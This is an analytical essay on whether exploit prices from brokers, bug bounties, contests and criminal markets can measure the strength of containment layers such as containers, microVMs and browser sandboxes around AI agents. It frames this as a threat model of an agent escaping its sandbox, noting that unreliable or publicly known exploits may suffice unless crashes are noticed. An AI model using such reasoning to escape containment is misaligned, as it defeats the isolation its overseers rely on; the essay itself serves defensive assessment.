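# Using exploit market prices to measure the strength of AI containment boundaries

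## What an exploit price is and what it can say about an isolation layer

An AI agent is software in which a language model carries out tasks by running commands, writing and executing code, and browsing the web. Developers cannot be sure beforehand what that code will do, so they run it behind a containment boundary, a technical barrier meant to keep the code from reaching the host machine, other users or the network. These barriers are software, and software has flaws. People have traded in such flaws for more than twenty years. Software makers reward people who report them, contests give prizes for demonstrating them, and brokers buy working attacks to resell, mostly to governments. As a result, attacks that get through many of the barriers used for AI agents have a dollar price.

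That figure would be valuable if it measured strength, because direct measures are scarce. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu, 2016) found that researchers could measure the strength of building blocks such as ciphers fairly well, but that their measures for whole systems were much less developed. A price at least comes from people who break such systems for a living. The first question to settle is whether it reflects how hard the system was to break or only how badly someone wanted it broken.

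### The layers around an agent

A browser sandbox isolates a web page's code from the files and other programs on the user's computer. A kernel is the core of an operating system, and it isolates programs and user accounts from one another and from the hardware. A container is a group of processes that the kernel isolates from the rest of the machine, although they still share that kernel. A hypervisor runs virtual machines, each with its own kernel, and isolates them from one another and from the host. A microVM is a virtual machine on a deliberately small hypervisor layer, such as Firecracker. It provides the same isolation as an ordinary virtual machine, with less code for an attacker to target.

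*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five products for running AI-written code and divides these nested layers into four levels. From the inside out, they are the agent's program, the kernel that answers the program's requests, the runtime that mediates between the sandbox and the machine, and the host's own kernel. The products differ most at the second level. A microVM gives the program a separate kernel, gVisor gives it an imitation kernel that runs as an ordinary program, and a container gives it the host's kernel. In the container product that Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested, code inside the sandbox saw the host's exact version string.

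The exploits an attacker has to buy or build depend on the isolation layer. Local privilege escalation means going from an ordinary user account to full control of a machine, usually through a flaw in the kernel. One such flaw can be enough to escape a container. Inside a microVM, the same flaw gives control of only the guest's kernel, and the attacker still has to get past the hypervisor layer. The cost of an escape is the sum of the costs of passing each barrier on the cheapest available route. An agent that starts with a command line inside a container doesn't have to get through a browser sandbox, so the price of a browser exploit is irrelevant to its containment.

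### What changes hands, and where

A vulnerability is a software flaw that someone can use to break a security rule. An exploit is working code that uses one or more vulnerabilities to cross a barrier. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed. An n-day is a publicly known vulnerability that can still be exploited on systems that nobody has updated. A full chain joins several exploits to get through every layer of a product's protection. A single operation can use up several zero-days. Ablon and Bogart (2017), researchers at the RAND Corporation, note in *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* that the Stuxnet worm, which attacked Iran's nuclear programme, relied on four in Microsoft software.

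*What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) distinguishes four things that can be sold: the defect itself, a validated component that turns the defect into a useful capability, the complete chain, and access to a target, which is what the end customer wanted all along. People often quote "the price of a bug" without saying which of the four they mean. Most defects never become weapons. Even two exploits against the same product may not be comparable, according to Mark Dowd, an exploit seller. "They're not like burgers", he said on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, explaining that the appeal of each one depends on its particular properties and on the customer's mission.

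Prices for vulnerabilities and exploits appear in four places. A product's maker may offer a bounty for reporting one, because it wants to fix the flaw. A contest pays a prize for a successful demonstration under published rules. A broker advertises what it will pay for each kind of exploit. The fourth place is private sales between developers, brokers, governments and criminals, which outsiders learn of only occasionally. Allodi (2017), in *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, needed about six months to build an identity credible enough to enter one Russian criminal market. Exploits recorded there from 2010 to 2017 were priced at $150 to $8,000 each and overwhelmingly targeted known flaws.

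The prices on a broker's list and the advertised maximum of a bounty are posted prices, meaning amounts a buyer says it will pay. Prices in private sales, contest winnings and individual bounty awards are amounts somebody actually paid. The two look alike in a headline but support quite different conclusions.

### Schechter's cost to break

The idea of measuring a system's strength by such payments goes back to Stuart Schechter, then at Harvard. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (2002), Schechter argued that makers had little reason to invest in security because customers could not tell secure products from insecure ones. To fix this, he proposed measuring a system's cost to break, which is "the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability" in it.

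Schechter took the measure from cryptography, where analysts estimate what an adversary would spend on the cheapest equipment and the best known methods. The firm RSA had already put money behind an estimate of this kind, with rewards of up to $200,000 for breaking the keys of its system. A cost in dollars lets a defender redo the attacker's own sum. If nobody can break a system for less than $1,000, it is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief. (Schechter added in a footnote that this assumes the thief cannot spread the cost over ten or more thefts. For isolation layers the assumption is shaky, since one exploit for a widely used hypervisor may work on every unpatched copy of it.)

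No formula gives this cost for ordinary software, so Schechter proposed using a market to find it. The maker offers a small reward for any new vulnerability, raises it over time, and fixes each flaw as reports come in. Suppose one tester can find a flaw for $500. That tester would like to wait until the reward reaches $5,000, but a second tester who can find it for $800 would claim the reward long before then. Competition therefore keeps the price close to the lowest cost. A companion paper, *How to Buy Better Testing* (Schechter, 2002), measures a product's quality by the market price to find, demonstrate and report a defect. Schechter's thesis later called this the "market price of vulnerability", and Financial Cryptography's *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006) took up the term, using the price as a proxy for the strength of security.

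*Quantitative Approaches to Software Security & Information Privacy* (Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues, 2005), a conference poster on which Schechter worked, breaks the risk to a system into the number of potential adversaries, their incentive to attack, the danger that attacking poses to them, and the time, effort and other resources that a successful attack requires. It uses the term "security strength" only for the last of these, but an exploit price can change with any of the four. If a government suddenly takes an interest in a product's users, the incentive to attack the product goes up and the price of an exploit probably does too, even though the product is just as hard to break as before.

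### What a price bounds

Let *C* be a seller's expected cost of producing one exploit, *P* the price in a completed sale, and *V* what the exploit is worth to the buyer. One would expect

*C* ≤ *P* ≤ *V*.

The right-hand half holds because no buyer knowingly pays more than the exploit is worth to them. The left-hand half, *C* ≤ *P*, should hold on average for sellers who stay in business, but it can fail in any particular deal. *C* is an expected cost, so it includes failed searches. If a search costs $20,000 and succeeds one time in four, *C* is $80,000, even though a lucky researcher may have spent only $20,000. Sellers also weigh *C* against the likely price before they start searching. Once they have the exploit, the money is already spent, and a seller with no better offer might accept $30,000.

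Price can also fail to reflect the cost of the work because an exploit is easy to copy. Financial Cryptography relayed a report that Russian hackers had sold an exploit for a Windows flaw to anyone who could pay $4,000. Twenty buyers (a hypothetical number) would have brought in $80,000, so the price of one copy could be far below the cost of developing the exploit. Even when a sale is supposed to be exclusive, Smeets points out in *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal*, the broker may sell the exploit to others, and the developer may have offered it to several brokers.

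Other deals inflate *P*. Ellis reports commissions of roughly 15 to 17 per cent from two former brokers, and this money never reaches the person who did the work. Some buyers also pay for maintenance, because each update to the target can stop an exploit chain from working. A price that includes maintenance is a poor guide to what one break costs. According to Ellis, maintenance on the hardest targets costs more than discovery and development combined within 12 to 18 months.

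The cost to break, *K*, is the lowest expected cost among everyone capable of attacking the layer. So *K* ≤ *C* for any seller and, subject to the exceptions above, *K* ≤ *P*, which means a completed sale sets an upper bound on the cost to break. Schechter reached the same bound more directly, arguing that if a tester will sell an exploit for a given sum, a criminal could have bought it for that sum.

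A sale price gives no matching lower bound on *K*. A sale at $500,000 is compatible with a *K* of $10,000 if the buyer was eager and the person who could have done the work for $10,000 was busy or had never heard of the buyer. Anyone arguing that a layer will hold needs a lower bound. Schechter proposed using a standing reward that nobody claims, but the strength of that evidence depends heavily on who was looking.

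A claimed reward works much like a sale, with extra terms. Write *R* for the reward, *F* for what the publicity is worth to the claimant, and *W* for the part of the work that the claimant had already done for other reasons. The decision to go after the reward then suggests

*C* ≤ *R* + *F* + *W*.

*Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004), which recasts Schechter's market as an auction, gives good reasons to take both extra terms seriously. Plenty of security analysts were reporting flaws for no money, either for their reputation or because they enjoyed the work. Testers also need to learn a product only once and can then spread that effort over many finds. Some users find a flaw by accident, and a reward paid to one of them doesn't show how much work the next flaw will take to find. Where *F* and *W* are small, *R* is a reasonable ceiling on *C*. But if a doctoral student spends two years studying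 the kernel and then collects $10,000 for a flaw in it, $10,000 is much too low a ceiling.

A posted price without a sale bounds neither cost nor value. Perhaps nobody can supply the exploit at that price, or many people could but distrust the buyer or have a better one. The buyer may also offer less once someone has the exploit to sell, or may have published the price largely as advertising. A broker's list doesn't seem to be even a rough ceiling on what sellers get, although Ellis treats it as one, calling it a "bounding curve". *RAND Zero Days Thousands of Nights* (blkstone, 2017) quotes a passage of the RAND study in which one vulnerability research firm put its own prices at three to five times those on the published list of the broker Zerodium. A list can evidently be too high or too low, and a reader can't tell which from the list alone.

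### When price follows cost

*P* can fall anywhere between *C* and *V*, which may be far apart, and its position depends mainly on how many people could supply the exploit. Suppose three sellers could each break some layer, at expected costs of $50,000, $70,000 and $100,000, and a working exploit is worth $600,000 to the only buyer. If all three compete, the seller with the lowest cost can charge just under $70,000 before the second undercuts the offer. If the buyer can find only that seller, the two could agree on any price between $50,000 and $600,000. An even split, which is only an assumption, gives $325,000.

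Now change one thing at a time. All the figures are invented.

| Situation | Sellers' expected costs | Worth to the buyer | Price with three competing sellers | Price with the cheapest seller alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $50,000, $70,000, $100,000 | $600,000 | just under $70,000 | $325,000 |
| Layer becomes twice as costly to break | $100,000, $140,000, $200,000 | $600,000 | just under $140,000 | $350,000 |
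| Exploit becomes twice as valuable | $50,000, $70,000, $100,000 | $1,200,000 | just under $70,000 | $625,000 |

When sellers compete, the price doubles if the layer becomes twice as costly to break, and doesn't change if only the exploit's value to the buyer rises. The lone seller's price depends mostly on that value, rising by about 8 per cent when the cost doubles and by 92 per cent when the value doubles. Taking the lone seller's $325,000 as the cost to break would also overstate that cost by a factor of six and a half.

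The evidence on zero-days points towards the lone seller. Ablon and Bogart studied more than 200 real zero-days and their exploits, and found that developing a working exploit took a median of 22 days, not counting the search for the flaw. About 31 per cent took less than a week and 10 per cent took more than 90 days, according to Threatpost's *Zero Days Have Staying Power*. If labour set the price, prices should follow those differences, but Ablon and Bogart attribute most of the price to the exploit's inherent value, the lack of supply and other factors. According to the passage that blkstone quotes, the buyer can often decide what to buy and for how much, however long the exploit took to make. The data are from 2017 and describe human labour, so the number of days has probably changed a good deal since. The reasons for the gap between price and labour depend less on who or what does the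 work.

One of the findings also bears on Schechter's mechanism, since the chance that two people find the same zero-day was only about 5.7 per cent a year. Ozment had already argued that a tester who need not fear a rival finding the same flaw has less reason to sell early and cheaply. But a buyer who wants a way through a layer may not care which flaw provides it, so sellers with different flaws can still undercut one another if the buyer knows of them and they offer the same thing.

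Exploits for known flaws should be priced differently, because no seller has exclusive knowledge of a published flaw. The low prices Allodi recorded, in data covering 23 vendors in one market, fit this explanation. They also fit the simpler explanation that an exploit for a published flaw takes less work, and we can't tell the two apart from prices alone.

An exploit's price also depends on how many buyers compete for it. Greenstadt and colleagues note that one small firm, iDefense, was the only buyer of vulnerability reports until 2005, when TippingPoint began to compete with it. A sole buyer facing many sellers can keep the price near the sellers' costs, while rival buyers bid it up towards what the exploit is worth to them. Payments are therefore most likely to follow cost when one payer offers a reward that many skilled people are free to claim. Governments bidding for a rare full chain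 are close to the opposite case, with several buyers and few sellers.

### Checking price against effort

An agent locked in a sandbox would ordinarily have to make its own exploit because it has no broker to buy one from. A developer therefore wants to know how much effort a break requires, and a market price is relevant as evidence of that effort. The test for any layer is whether the price predicts how much effort it took to break that layer.

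The test requires a record of effort that is independent of the price, such as days of skilled work, money spent on computing, or the number of failed attempts. The price and the effort must also describe the same job. A reward for a full exploit chain on an updated system cannot be compared with the labour that went into one exploit for a known flaw, and a price from before a major hardening of the software is weak evidence of the effort needed after it.

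A price that overstates a layer's strength is more dangerous than one that understates it. If an exploit for a layer commands a high price and somebody then gets through with little effort, anyone who relied on the price trusted the layer too much. A small reward for long, difficult work makes the layer look weaker than it is, which wastes money but is unlikely to let an agent out.

Prices could also pass a weaker version of the test and fail the stronger one. Ozment thought that the real value of a reward was in showing that one product is more secure than its rivals. Prices might correctly rank a container below a microVM and still be wrong by a factor of ten about the cost of breaking either. That ranking would help a developer choose between layers, but the dollar figure itself has to be roughly right for the developer to judge whether the better layer is strong enough for a particular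 model.

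## Broker price lists and sales on record

Most quoted exploit prices come from lists that brokers publish to attract independent researchers with exploits to sell. The most frequently cited lists are from Zerodium, Crowdfense and Operation Zero. These lists often mention remote code execution, which means running code on a device from a distance, and zero-click exploits, which do this without the user having to open or tap anything.

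### Three public lists

Chaouki Bekrar founded Zerodium in 2015 and the firm published its first price chart that year. The top entry was $500,000 for an iOS exploit, according to SecurityWeek's *Zerodium Publishes Prices for Zero-Day Exploits*, although a special offer that autumn had gone up to $1 million. By 2017 Zerodium was offering up to $1.5 million for a remote iPhone jailbreak that needed no action from the user. Security Affairs' *Zerodium payouts for Messaging, Email App Exploits are $500,000* also lists prices of up to $100,000 at that time for some smaller pieces, including sandbox escapes and local privilege escalation through the kernel. Zerodium's highest price was $2.5 million for an Android chain in September 2019, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), which AI research agents compiled from press reports, court records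 and archived lists. Zerodium appears to have closed in early 2025, when SecurityWeek found its social media posts gone and only an encryption key on its website.

Crowdfense, a Dubai firm, offered up to $3 million for a full phone chain in 2019. SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* reported that its 2024 list offered up to $9 million for a zero-click chain delivered by text message, $7 million for iOS and $5 million for Android. For a Chrome exploit that combined remote code execution with local privilege escalation, the firm offered $2 million to $3 million, about ten times Google's own maximum of $250,000. A browser sandbox escape alone was worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Crowdfense is still buying, and ForkLog's *The zero-day market* gives the same maximums for iOS and Android as of May 2026.

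The largest offer came from Operation Zero, a Russian broker that opened in 2021. In September 2023 it raised its price for a full chain against an iPhone or an Android phone from $200,000 to $20 million, "due to high demand on the market", according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Zero-Day Acquisition Firm Offers $20 Million for Android, iOS Exploits*. The *Confirmed Historical Prices* compilation puts the US National Security Agency's entire 2013 budget for covert purchases of vulnerabilities at $25.1 million. By August 2025 the firm's head, Sergey Zelenyuk, was offering $2.5 million, according to the same compilation. The difficulty of breaking into a phone did not change in proportion to these offers, which rose a hundredfold in one week of 2023 and fell by a factor of eight over the next two years. SecurityWeek's *US Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* reported that the US government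 sanctioned Zelenyuk and the firm in February 2026.

The table gives the highest posted price in each category. A dash means these reports give no figure, though the broker may have had one.

| Broker and year | Phones | Browsers | Sandbox escape or privilege escalation alone | Hypervisors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zerodium, 2015 | $500,000 (iOS) | $80,000 | $50,000 | – |
| Zerodium, 2017 | $1.5 million (iOS) | – | $100,000 | $80,000 (ESXi) |
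| Zerodium, 2019 | $2.5 million (Android) | $500,000 (Chrome) | – | $500,000 (ESXi, Hyper-V) |
| Crowdfense, 2019 | $3 million | $1.5 million (Chrome) | – | – |
| Crowdfense, 2024 | $9 million (by text message) | $3.5 million (Safari) | hundreds of thousands | – |
| Operation Zero, 2023 | $20 million | – | – | – |
| Operation Zero, 2025 | $2.5 million | – | – | – |

### What the customers want

Phone exploits top all three lists because the brokers' customers, mainly intelligence and military agencies, want access to phones. ForkLog reports that the product most in demand is still a way to break into a smartphone without leaving a trace. An agency seldom needs to break out of a virtual machine on a server to read one person's messages.

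Zerodium's hypervisor prices are the clearest example. VMware ESXi and Microsoft Hyper-V are hypervisors that companies run on their servers. Zerodium offered $80,000 for an escape from ESXi to the host in August 2017, according to Paganini (2019), in *Zerodium $500,000 for VMware ESXi, Microsoft Hyper-V Exploits*. The price reached $200,000 early in 2019 and $500,000 that March, rising more than sixfold in 19 months. Zerodium had no price for Hyper-V until that same March, when it also offered $500,000. Bekrar explained in SecurityWeek's *Zerodium Offers $500,000 for VMware ESXi, Microsoft Hyper-V Exploits* that there had been "low to no interest in this product from our customers" and that demand had recently picked up.

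Bekrar said Zerodium raised its ESXi price because it believed the product had "many critical vulnerabilities" and its government customers needed exploits for it. Plentiful flaws should lower the cost to break, so the increase is hard to read as a sign of strength. Zerodium planned to keep the $500,000 offers for a couple of months and then adjust them based on the number of submissions. A cut after many submissions would have been evidence about difficulty, but an outsider would need to know how many had arrived, and a broker has little reason to publish that number.

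Price lists also leave out the exploits that agencies develop themselves. Lawfare points out that the National Security Agency has its own exploit developers and would not want to share their work with agencies that might expose it in short-term operations. If the best-funded buyer already produces a capability in-house, an independent researcher may get little for it, however hard it was to produce.

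A low price can still indicate that an exploit costs little to produce when demand is clearly strong. Trend Micro's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* examined a defunct Chinese price list from the Nvwa Project, on which flaws in edge devices (the firewalls and gateways between a company's network and the internet) were significantly cheaper than exploits for users' own machines. State-sponsored attackers often target edge devices, so the low prices more likely reflect an ample supply of flaws than a lack of interest.

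The press accounts of the three lists give no price for escaping a container, gVisor or a microVM such as Firecracker, so that kind of inference isn't possible for the isolation layers around AI agents. Hyper-V went straight from having no listed price to $500,000, which suggests that a missing price isn't evidence of strength or weakness.

### What the contract adds to a price

In 2015 intruders published the emails of Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold surveillance software to governments. In *Hacking Team*, Tsyrklevich (2015) used them to reconstruct the company's exploit purchases. The emails remain some of the best evidence of what an exploit deal contains.

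Exclusive rights can greatly increase an exploit's price. Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian freelancer, sold Hacking Team non-exclusive Adobe Flash exploits for $39,000 to $45,000 each and charged about three times as much for exclusive rights. Another seller, Vulnerabilities Brokerage International, took only 20 per cent off a $105,000 Firefox exploit for a buyer who didn't need exclusivity. An exploit with a non-exclusive price of $40,000 would therefore sell exclusively for $120,000 on Toropov's terms and $50,000 on the other firm's, though the labour needed to produce it is the same. An exclusive buyer pays for the sales the seller gives up, which depend on the number of other customers.

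An exploit's price also depends on which software versions it must work on. Hacking Team bought an Adobe Reader exploit for $80,500, down from an asking price of $100,000, and discovered in testing that it failed on 64-bit Windows 8.1. The seller had never promised support for that version, and the developer offered to add it for another $30,000. *Confirmed Historical Prices* takes an older case from a 2007 paper by the researcher Charlie Miller, who received offers from two US agencies for a Linux zero-day. One agency offered $10,000. The other offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, and eventually paid $50,000 without that condition.

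Buyers also spread payments out in case the software's maker fixes the flaw. Hacking Team negotiated the price of a Windows privilege escalation exploit down from $150,000 to $95,000, with half due in four monthly instalments, although Tsyrklevich doubts that the sale went through. It paid Toropov roughly half the price of his first two exploits at once and the rest over the next two months, provided that Adobe had not patched them. When Adobe patched his third exploit within a month, he supplied a free replacement. Hacking Team therefore got four exploits from him for at most $124,000, or $31,000 each, although none of the contracts list that price.

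A warranty of a few months covers only a small part of a typical zero-day's life. In the private collection of zero-days that Ablon and Bogart studied, an average of 6.9 years passed between the discovery of a flaw and its public disclosure. ForkLog reports that faster updates from Apple and Google have since shortened exploits' lives. If so, buyers now have more reason to insist on staged payment and continued support.

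Broker prices cover exclusive rights, months of upkeep and reliability, most of which an escaping agent doesn't need. An exploit that crashes nine times and works on the tenth is enough for it to escape, unless someone notices the crashes and stops it. Because brokers list a more finished product than an escape requires, their prices are less relevant to measuring containment.

### The Williams sales

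How much brokers actually pay researchers is usually unclear, Smeets told Tech Monitor. Court records from one American case give unusual detail. Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, a part of the defence contractor L3Harris that builds exploits for the US government and its allies. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole at least eight exploit components from the company and sold them to a Russian broker, which the US Treasury later identified as Operation Zero. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts the contracts at up to $4 million in cryptocurrency and the amount he received at $1.3 million.

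Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* gives the terms of several contracts from the court papers. Williams signed the earliest, in 2022, for about $240,000. He agreed to sell another tool for $2 million in December 2023 and another for $500,000 in June 2025. The June 2025 contract set $300,000 due up front and the rest in two payments of $100,000. Operation Zero generally paid only after confirming that the code worked, and later instalments depended on the code still working. One contract added at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

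The contracts average $500,000 for each of the eight components, and the receipts average $162,500. *Confirmed Historical Prices* concludes that Operation Zero's advertised ceiling was 124 times what it really paid, but it compares the average receipt for Williams's components with a $20 million offer for a full chain against a phone. The court papers contain one fairer comparison. They describe the $2 million contract as "consistent with a public bug bounty" that the buyer had advertised in September 2023, so in that deal, at least, the broker agreed to roughly its posted price.

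Williams received about a third of what the contracts promised, or perhaps somewhat more, since Zetter Zero Day notes that the court papers refer to upfront payments "in excess of" $1.3 million. His arrest explains little of the $2.7 million shortfall. The FBI confronted him in August 2025, before the last instalment of the $500,000 contract was due, but at most $200,000 of that contract was unpaid. The rest of the shortfall presumably consisted of instalments and support payments whose conditions were never met.

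The case is almost useless as a measure of cost to break, though, because Williams had stolen the tools and Trenchant had paid to develop them. The court papers also don't identify the products the tools targeted, so nobody can match the $2 million to a particular browser, kernel or hypervisor.

The tools were also worth very different amounts to different people. Williams admitted that his conduct had cost Trenchant $35 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. That figure comes from his own estimate for just two of the eight tools, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay*. In May 2026 the court ordered him to pay $10 million in restitution, on top of $1.3 million he already owed. The Treasury said that Operation Zero had resold the tools to "at least one unauthorized user", according to Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian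 firm* (2026).

### How far apart are posted and paid prices?

Sometimes a buyer pays more than the posted price. In March 2016 the FBI paid $900,000 for a way past the passcode of an iPhone 5C in its San Bernardino investigation, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices*. The seller was Azimuth Security, one of the two firms that later became Trenchant. Zerodium's regular maximum was then $500,000, for a remote iPhone attack. The FBI paid nearly twice as much for an attack that required physical access to the phone, probably because it needed to open this particular phone and few people could help.

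Little systematic research compares posted prices with the prices paid. Dellago, Simpson and Woods studied Zerodium's lists in *Characterising 0-Day Exploit Brokers* (2022). *Confirmed Historical Prices* credits them with finding that posted maximums rose by about 44 per cent a year. That is plausible, since Zerodium's top price rose from $500,000 in late 2015 to $2.5 million in September 2019, or about 52 per cent a year. The compilation also credits them with finding that deals close at 30 to 70 per cent of the posted maximum. That claim deserves much less weight because it requires evidence from completed sales, which price lists don't contain. Hacking Team's negotiations ended at 63 and 80 per cent of the sellers' asking prices, not of a broker's posted maximum, and the sale at 63 per cent probably fell through.

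A developer therefore can't estimate paid prices by multiplying posted prices by a constant. The paid price was close to the posted price for the $2 million contract with Williams, and well above it for the iPhone 5C, if Zerodium's list is a fair comparison at all.

### A sandbox escape with a record of labour

Hacking Team's emails contain one case with figures for both price and effort, and the barrier, a browser sandbox, is similar to those around AI agents. The company believed that established sellers were buying most of their exploits and passing on higher costs, so in April 2014 it went to a conference in Singapore to recruit researchers directly. There it met Eugene Ching, who had a proof of concept for local privilege escalation on Windows. By August, Ching had founded a company, Qavar, and signed a one-year consulting contract worth about $60,000. In April 2015 he was ready to deliver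 an exploit designed to work from inside the Chrome and Internet Explorer sandboxes, and he received a bonus of about $20,000 for it.

Eight months of the fee plus the bonus comes to roughly $60,000. Sellers were quoting Hacking Team $90,000 to $150,000 for comparable exploits in 2013 and 2014, so the market price was 1.5 to 2.5 times the cost of the labour. That's fairly close, but the estimate could be off in either direction, because it leaves out the work Ching did before the contract and includes any other work he did for Hacking Team during those eight months. The figures also apply to Windows as it was more than ten years ago.

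In the same emails, escaping a sandbox cost more than running code inside one. Toropov's Flash exploits sold for about $40,000 without exclusivity, while a Windows sandbox escape called HIGHWOOD by its seller cost $90,000 to $120,000, also without exclusivity. The escape may have been harder to make, but it was also more useful, because the seller's catalogue combined modified versions of it with both Flash and Adobe Reader exploits. Tsyrklevich thinks such price differences allow comparisons of difficulty but advises caution, since sellers have an incentive to quote high prices and many of the exploits on offer never sold.

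### Criminal markets

An attacker targeting a system that hasn't been updated can buy an exploit for a published vulnerability, which costs much less than a zero-day. Allodi collected prices for such exploits from a Russian criminal market by searching its forum for the standard identifiers of published vulnerabilities. The search returned 194 discussion threads and about 3,000 posts, and Allodi excluded sellers whom the community had banned or reported as cheats. The average price was $969, though the price of a single exploit was often an estimate because many sellers offered bundles. Some sellers instead rented out exploit kits by the week or month, which could further reduce the cost of an attack.

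Even these prices depend on the exploit code staying at least partly secret. The forum's administrators blocked a seller who was asking $3,000 for attack code against one Windows flaw, saying the code was public, "if not today, tomorrow". If a container host has missed an update, the price of a kernel zero-day is irrelevant to its safety, because the necessary exploit may cost a few hundred dollars or nothing.

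Criminal forums also carry offers of zero-days. In December, Antipov (2026) reported in *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* that the security firm BI.ZONE had examined advertisements for exploits from January to October 2026. Microsoft products accounted for 32 per cent of the offers, plugins and other parts of the website software WordPress for 15 per cent, and Linux for 7 per cent. The most common types were remote code execution, at 34 per cent, and local privilege escalation, at 27 per cent. Antipov's list of targets includes payment terminals and internet telephones but no hypervisor or container runtime.

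BI.ZONE counted offers, and sellers can exaggerate. Only a quarter of the advertisements claimed that the exploit worked on current versions. Still, the type of exploit that can be enough to escape a container is evidently common, even if few of the offers concern Linux. IT-Online reports that the security firm Kaspersky analyzed more than 20 listings and found average asking prices of about $100,000 for remote code execution and $60,000 for local privilege escalation. Buyers may have paid less.

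### Are exploits getting more expensive because they stay scarce?

In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Vlcek argues that exploits have become more expensive, although one would expect them to get cheaper if AI makes flaws cheaper to find. By Vlcek's account, the top broker price rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to $2.5 million in 2019 and is now $7 million to $9 million, even though automated tools for finding flaws improved throughout.

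The proposed explanation is scarcity. Anyone can prompt a public model to look for flaws, so whatever it finds for one user it will find for others. Such a flaw is worth almost nothing to a buyer, because its value depended on few people knowing about it. Buyers pay for the flaws that these models miss. As the models improve, fewer flaws remain hard to find, and the prices of those flaws rise.

Vlcek's company, AISLE, sells an AI system for finding flaws, and the article ends by offering readers an audit of their code. AISLE therefore has a commercial interest in the conclusion that public models aren't enough. The argument could still be right, so it is worth checking against the prices.

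All of Vlcek's figures are posted prices, and the series switches from Zerodium to Crowdfense between 2019 and today. The upward trend also holds for Crowdfense alone, whose maximum for an iPhone chain rose from $3 million in 2019 to $7 million in 2024, or about 18 per cent a year. But it was still $7 million in May 2026, after two years in which AI tools for finding flaws had improved greatly. Operation Zero's top price fell over part of the same period. This doesn't refute Vlcek, since brokers may leave old lists online. Zelenyuk said in 2023 that Zerodium and Crowdfense were probably paying more than their lists suggested. But the lists provide no evidence of a rise during the years that matter most to the argument.

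The earlier rise has other possible causes. Bekrar and Operation Zero both cited demand when they raised their prices. Phones have also gained more layers of protection, so a single flaw is less likely to be enough and buyers need longer chains. In 2022 Google paid $605,000 for an Android chain of five flaws, according to ForkLog, or $121,000 per flaw. Zerodium had offered $100,000 for a whole Android chain in 2015. The two buyers are too different for a strict comparison, but the figures show how the price of a chain could rise steeply while the price of each flaw hardly changed.

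Separating these explanations would require prices from completed sales of the same kind of exploit over several years, preferably with a count of the flaws in each, and no public record comes close to providing this. Ablon and Bogart's figure for how often two people find the same zero-day might have been used to check exclusivity, but it predates the tools that Vlcek describes.

Even if Vlcek is right, scarcity on the exploit market is a poor guide to containment. Buyers pay for flaws that others don't know about, but an agent only needs one that works on the machine where it is running. A flaw that every user of a public model can find has almost no resale value, but an agent can still use it to escape until somebody installs the fix.

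## The Chrome browser: a $250,000 reward and a $40,000 exploit

Broker prices reflect demand from a few government customers at least as much as the cost of making an exploit. Chrome allows a better test. Google publishes a reward for getting through all of the browser's protection and pays it to anyone who qualifies. A public contest sets separate prices for parts of the same job, and in 2026 several teams reported how much work their Chrome exploits had taken.

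Chrome runs a web page's code in a renderer, the process that turns the code into what the user sees. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) describes two barriers around that code. V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, confines most of the page's data to one region of memory, so a flaw in the engine doesn't immediately give an attacker control of the whole process. The operating system then restricts the renderer itself, so even an attacker who controls it can't freely reach the rest of the machine. An AI agent whose code runs as JavaScript in a web page would have to get through both barriers, while a program that already controls the renderer would only have to get past the operating system's restrictions, which are what people usually mean by Chrome's sandbox.

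### A price for the sandbox alone

According to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M*, Google pays up to $250,000 for a full exploit chain that reaches the browser process, which runs outside Chrome's sandbox, on the latest operating systems and hardware. That figure doesn't show how much is for escaping the sandbox and how much is for exploiting the renderer.

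Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers demonstrate exploits live for cash, offers separate prizes for the two. The security firm Trend Micro runs the contest through its Zero Day Initiative. The browser prizes for the Berlin event in May 2026 were as follows.

| Browser | Renderer only | Renderer plus sandbox escape | Renderer plus kernel exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | $75,000 | $175,000 | $125,000 |
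| Microsoft Edge | $75,000 | $175,000 | $125,000 |
| Safari | $75,000 | $125,000 | $175,000 |
| Firefox | $50,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

For Chrome, the sandbox escape adds $100,000 to the prize. This difference is only a rough estimate of the sandbox's price.

The main problem is that a prize is at best an upper bound on an exploit's cost, and the difference between two upper bounds isn't an upper bound on the difference in cost. Suppose a renderer exploit costs $70,000 to make and a full chain costs $80,000. The sandbox then adds $10,000. If the renderer exploit instead costs $20,000 and the full chain $170,000, the sandbox adds $150,000. In both cases, each exploit costs less than its prize.

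The schedule also lets an entrant earn $125,000 by escaping Chrome's sandbox through a flaw in the Windows kernel instead of one in Chrome. The same subtraction gives $50,000 for that route. Since the cheapest route sets the cost to break, $50,000 is the better of the two estimates for Chrome on Windows.

Even that figure doesn't carry over to other settings. The same contest pays $30,000 for a Windows 11 kernel exploit launched from an ordinary user account. A macOS kernel exploit earns $60,000 alone, but adds $100,000 to the reward for a Safari renderer exploit when the two are combined. The mark-up for starting from the browser is two-thirds on both systems. A kernel flaw may well be harder to reach from inside a browser sandbox, which would justify a higher price, but the identical mark-up looks more like an organiser's rule of thumb than a measurement of two different kernels.

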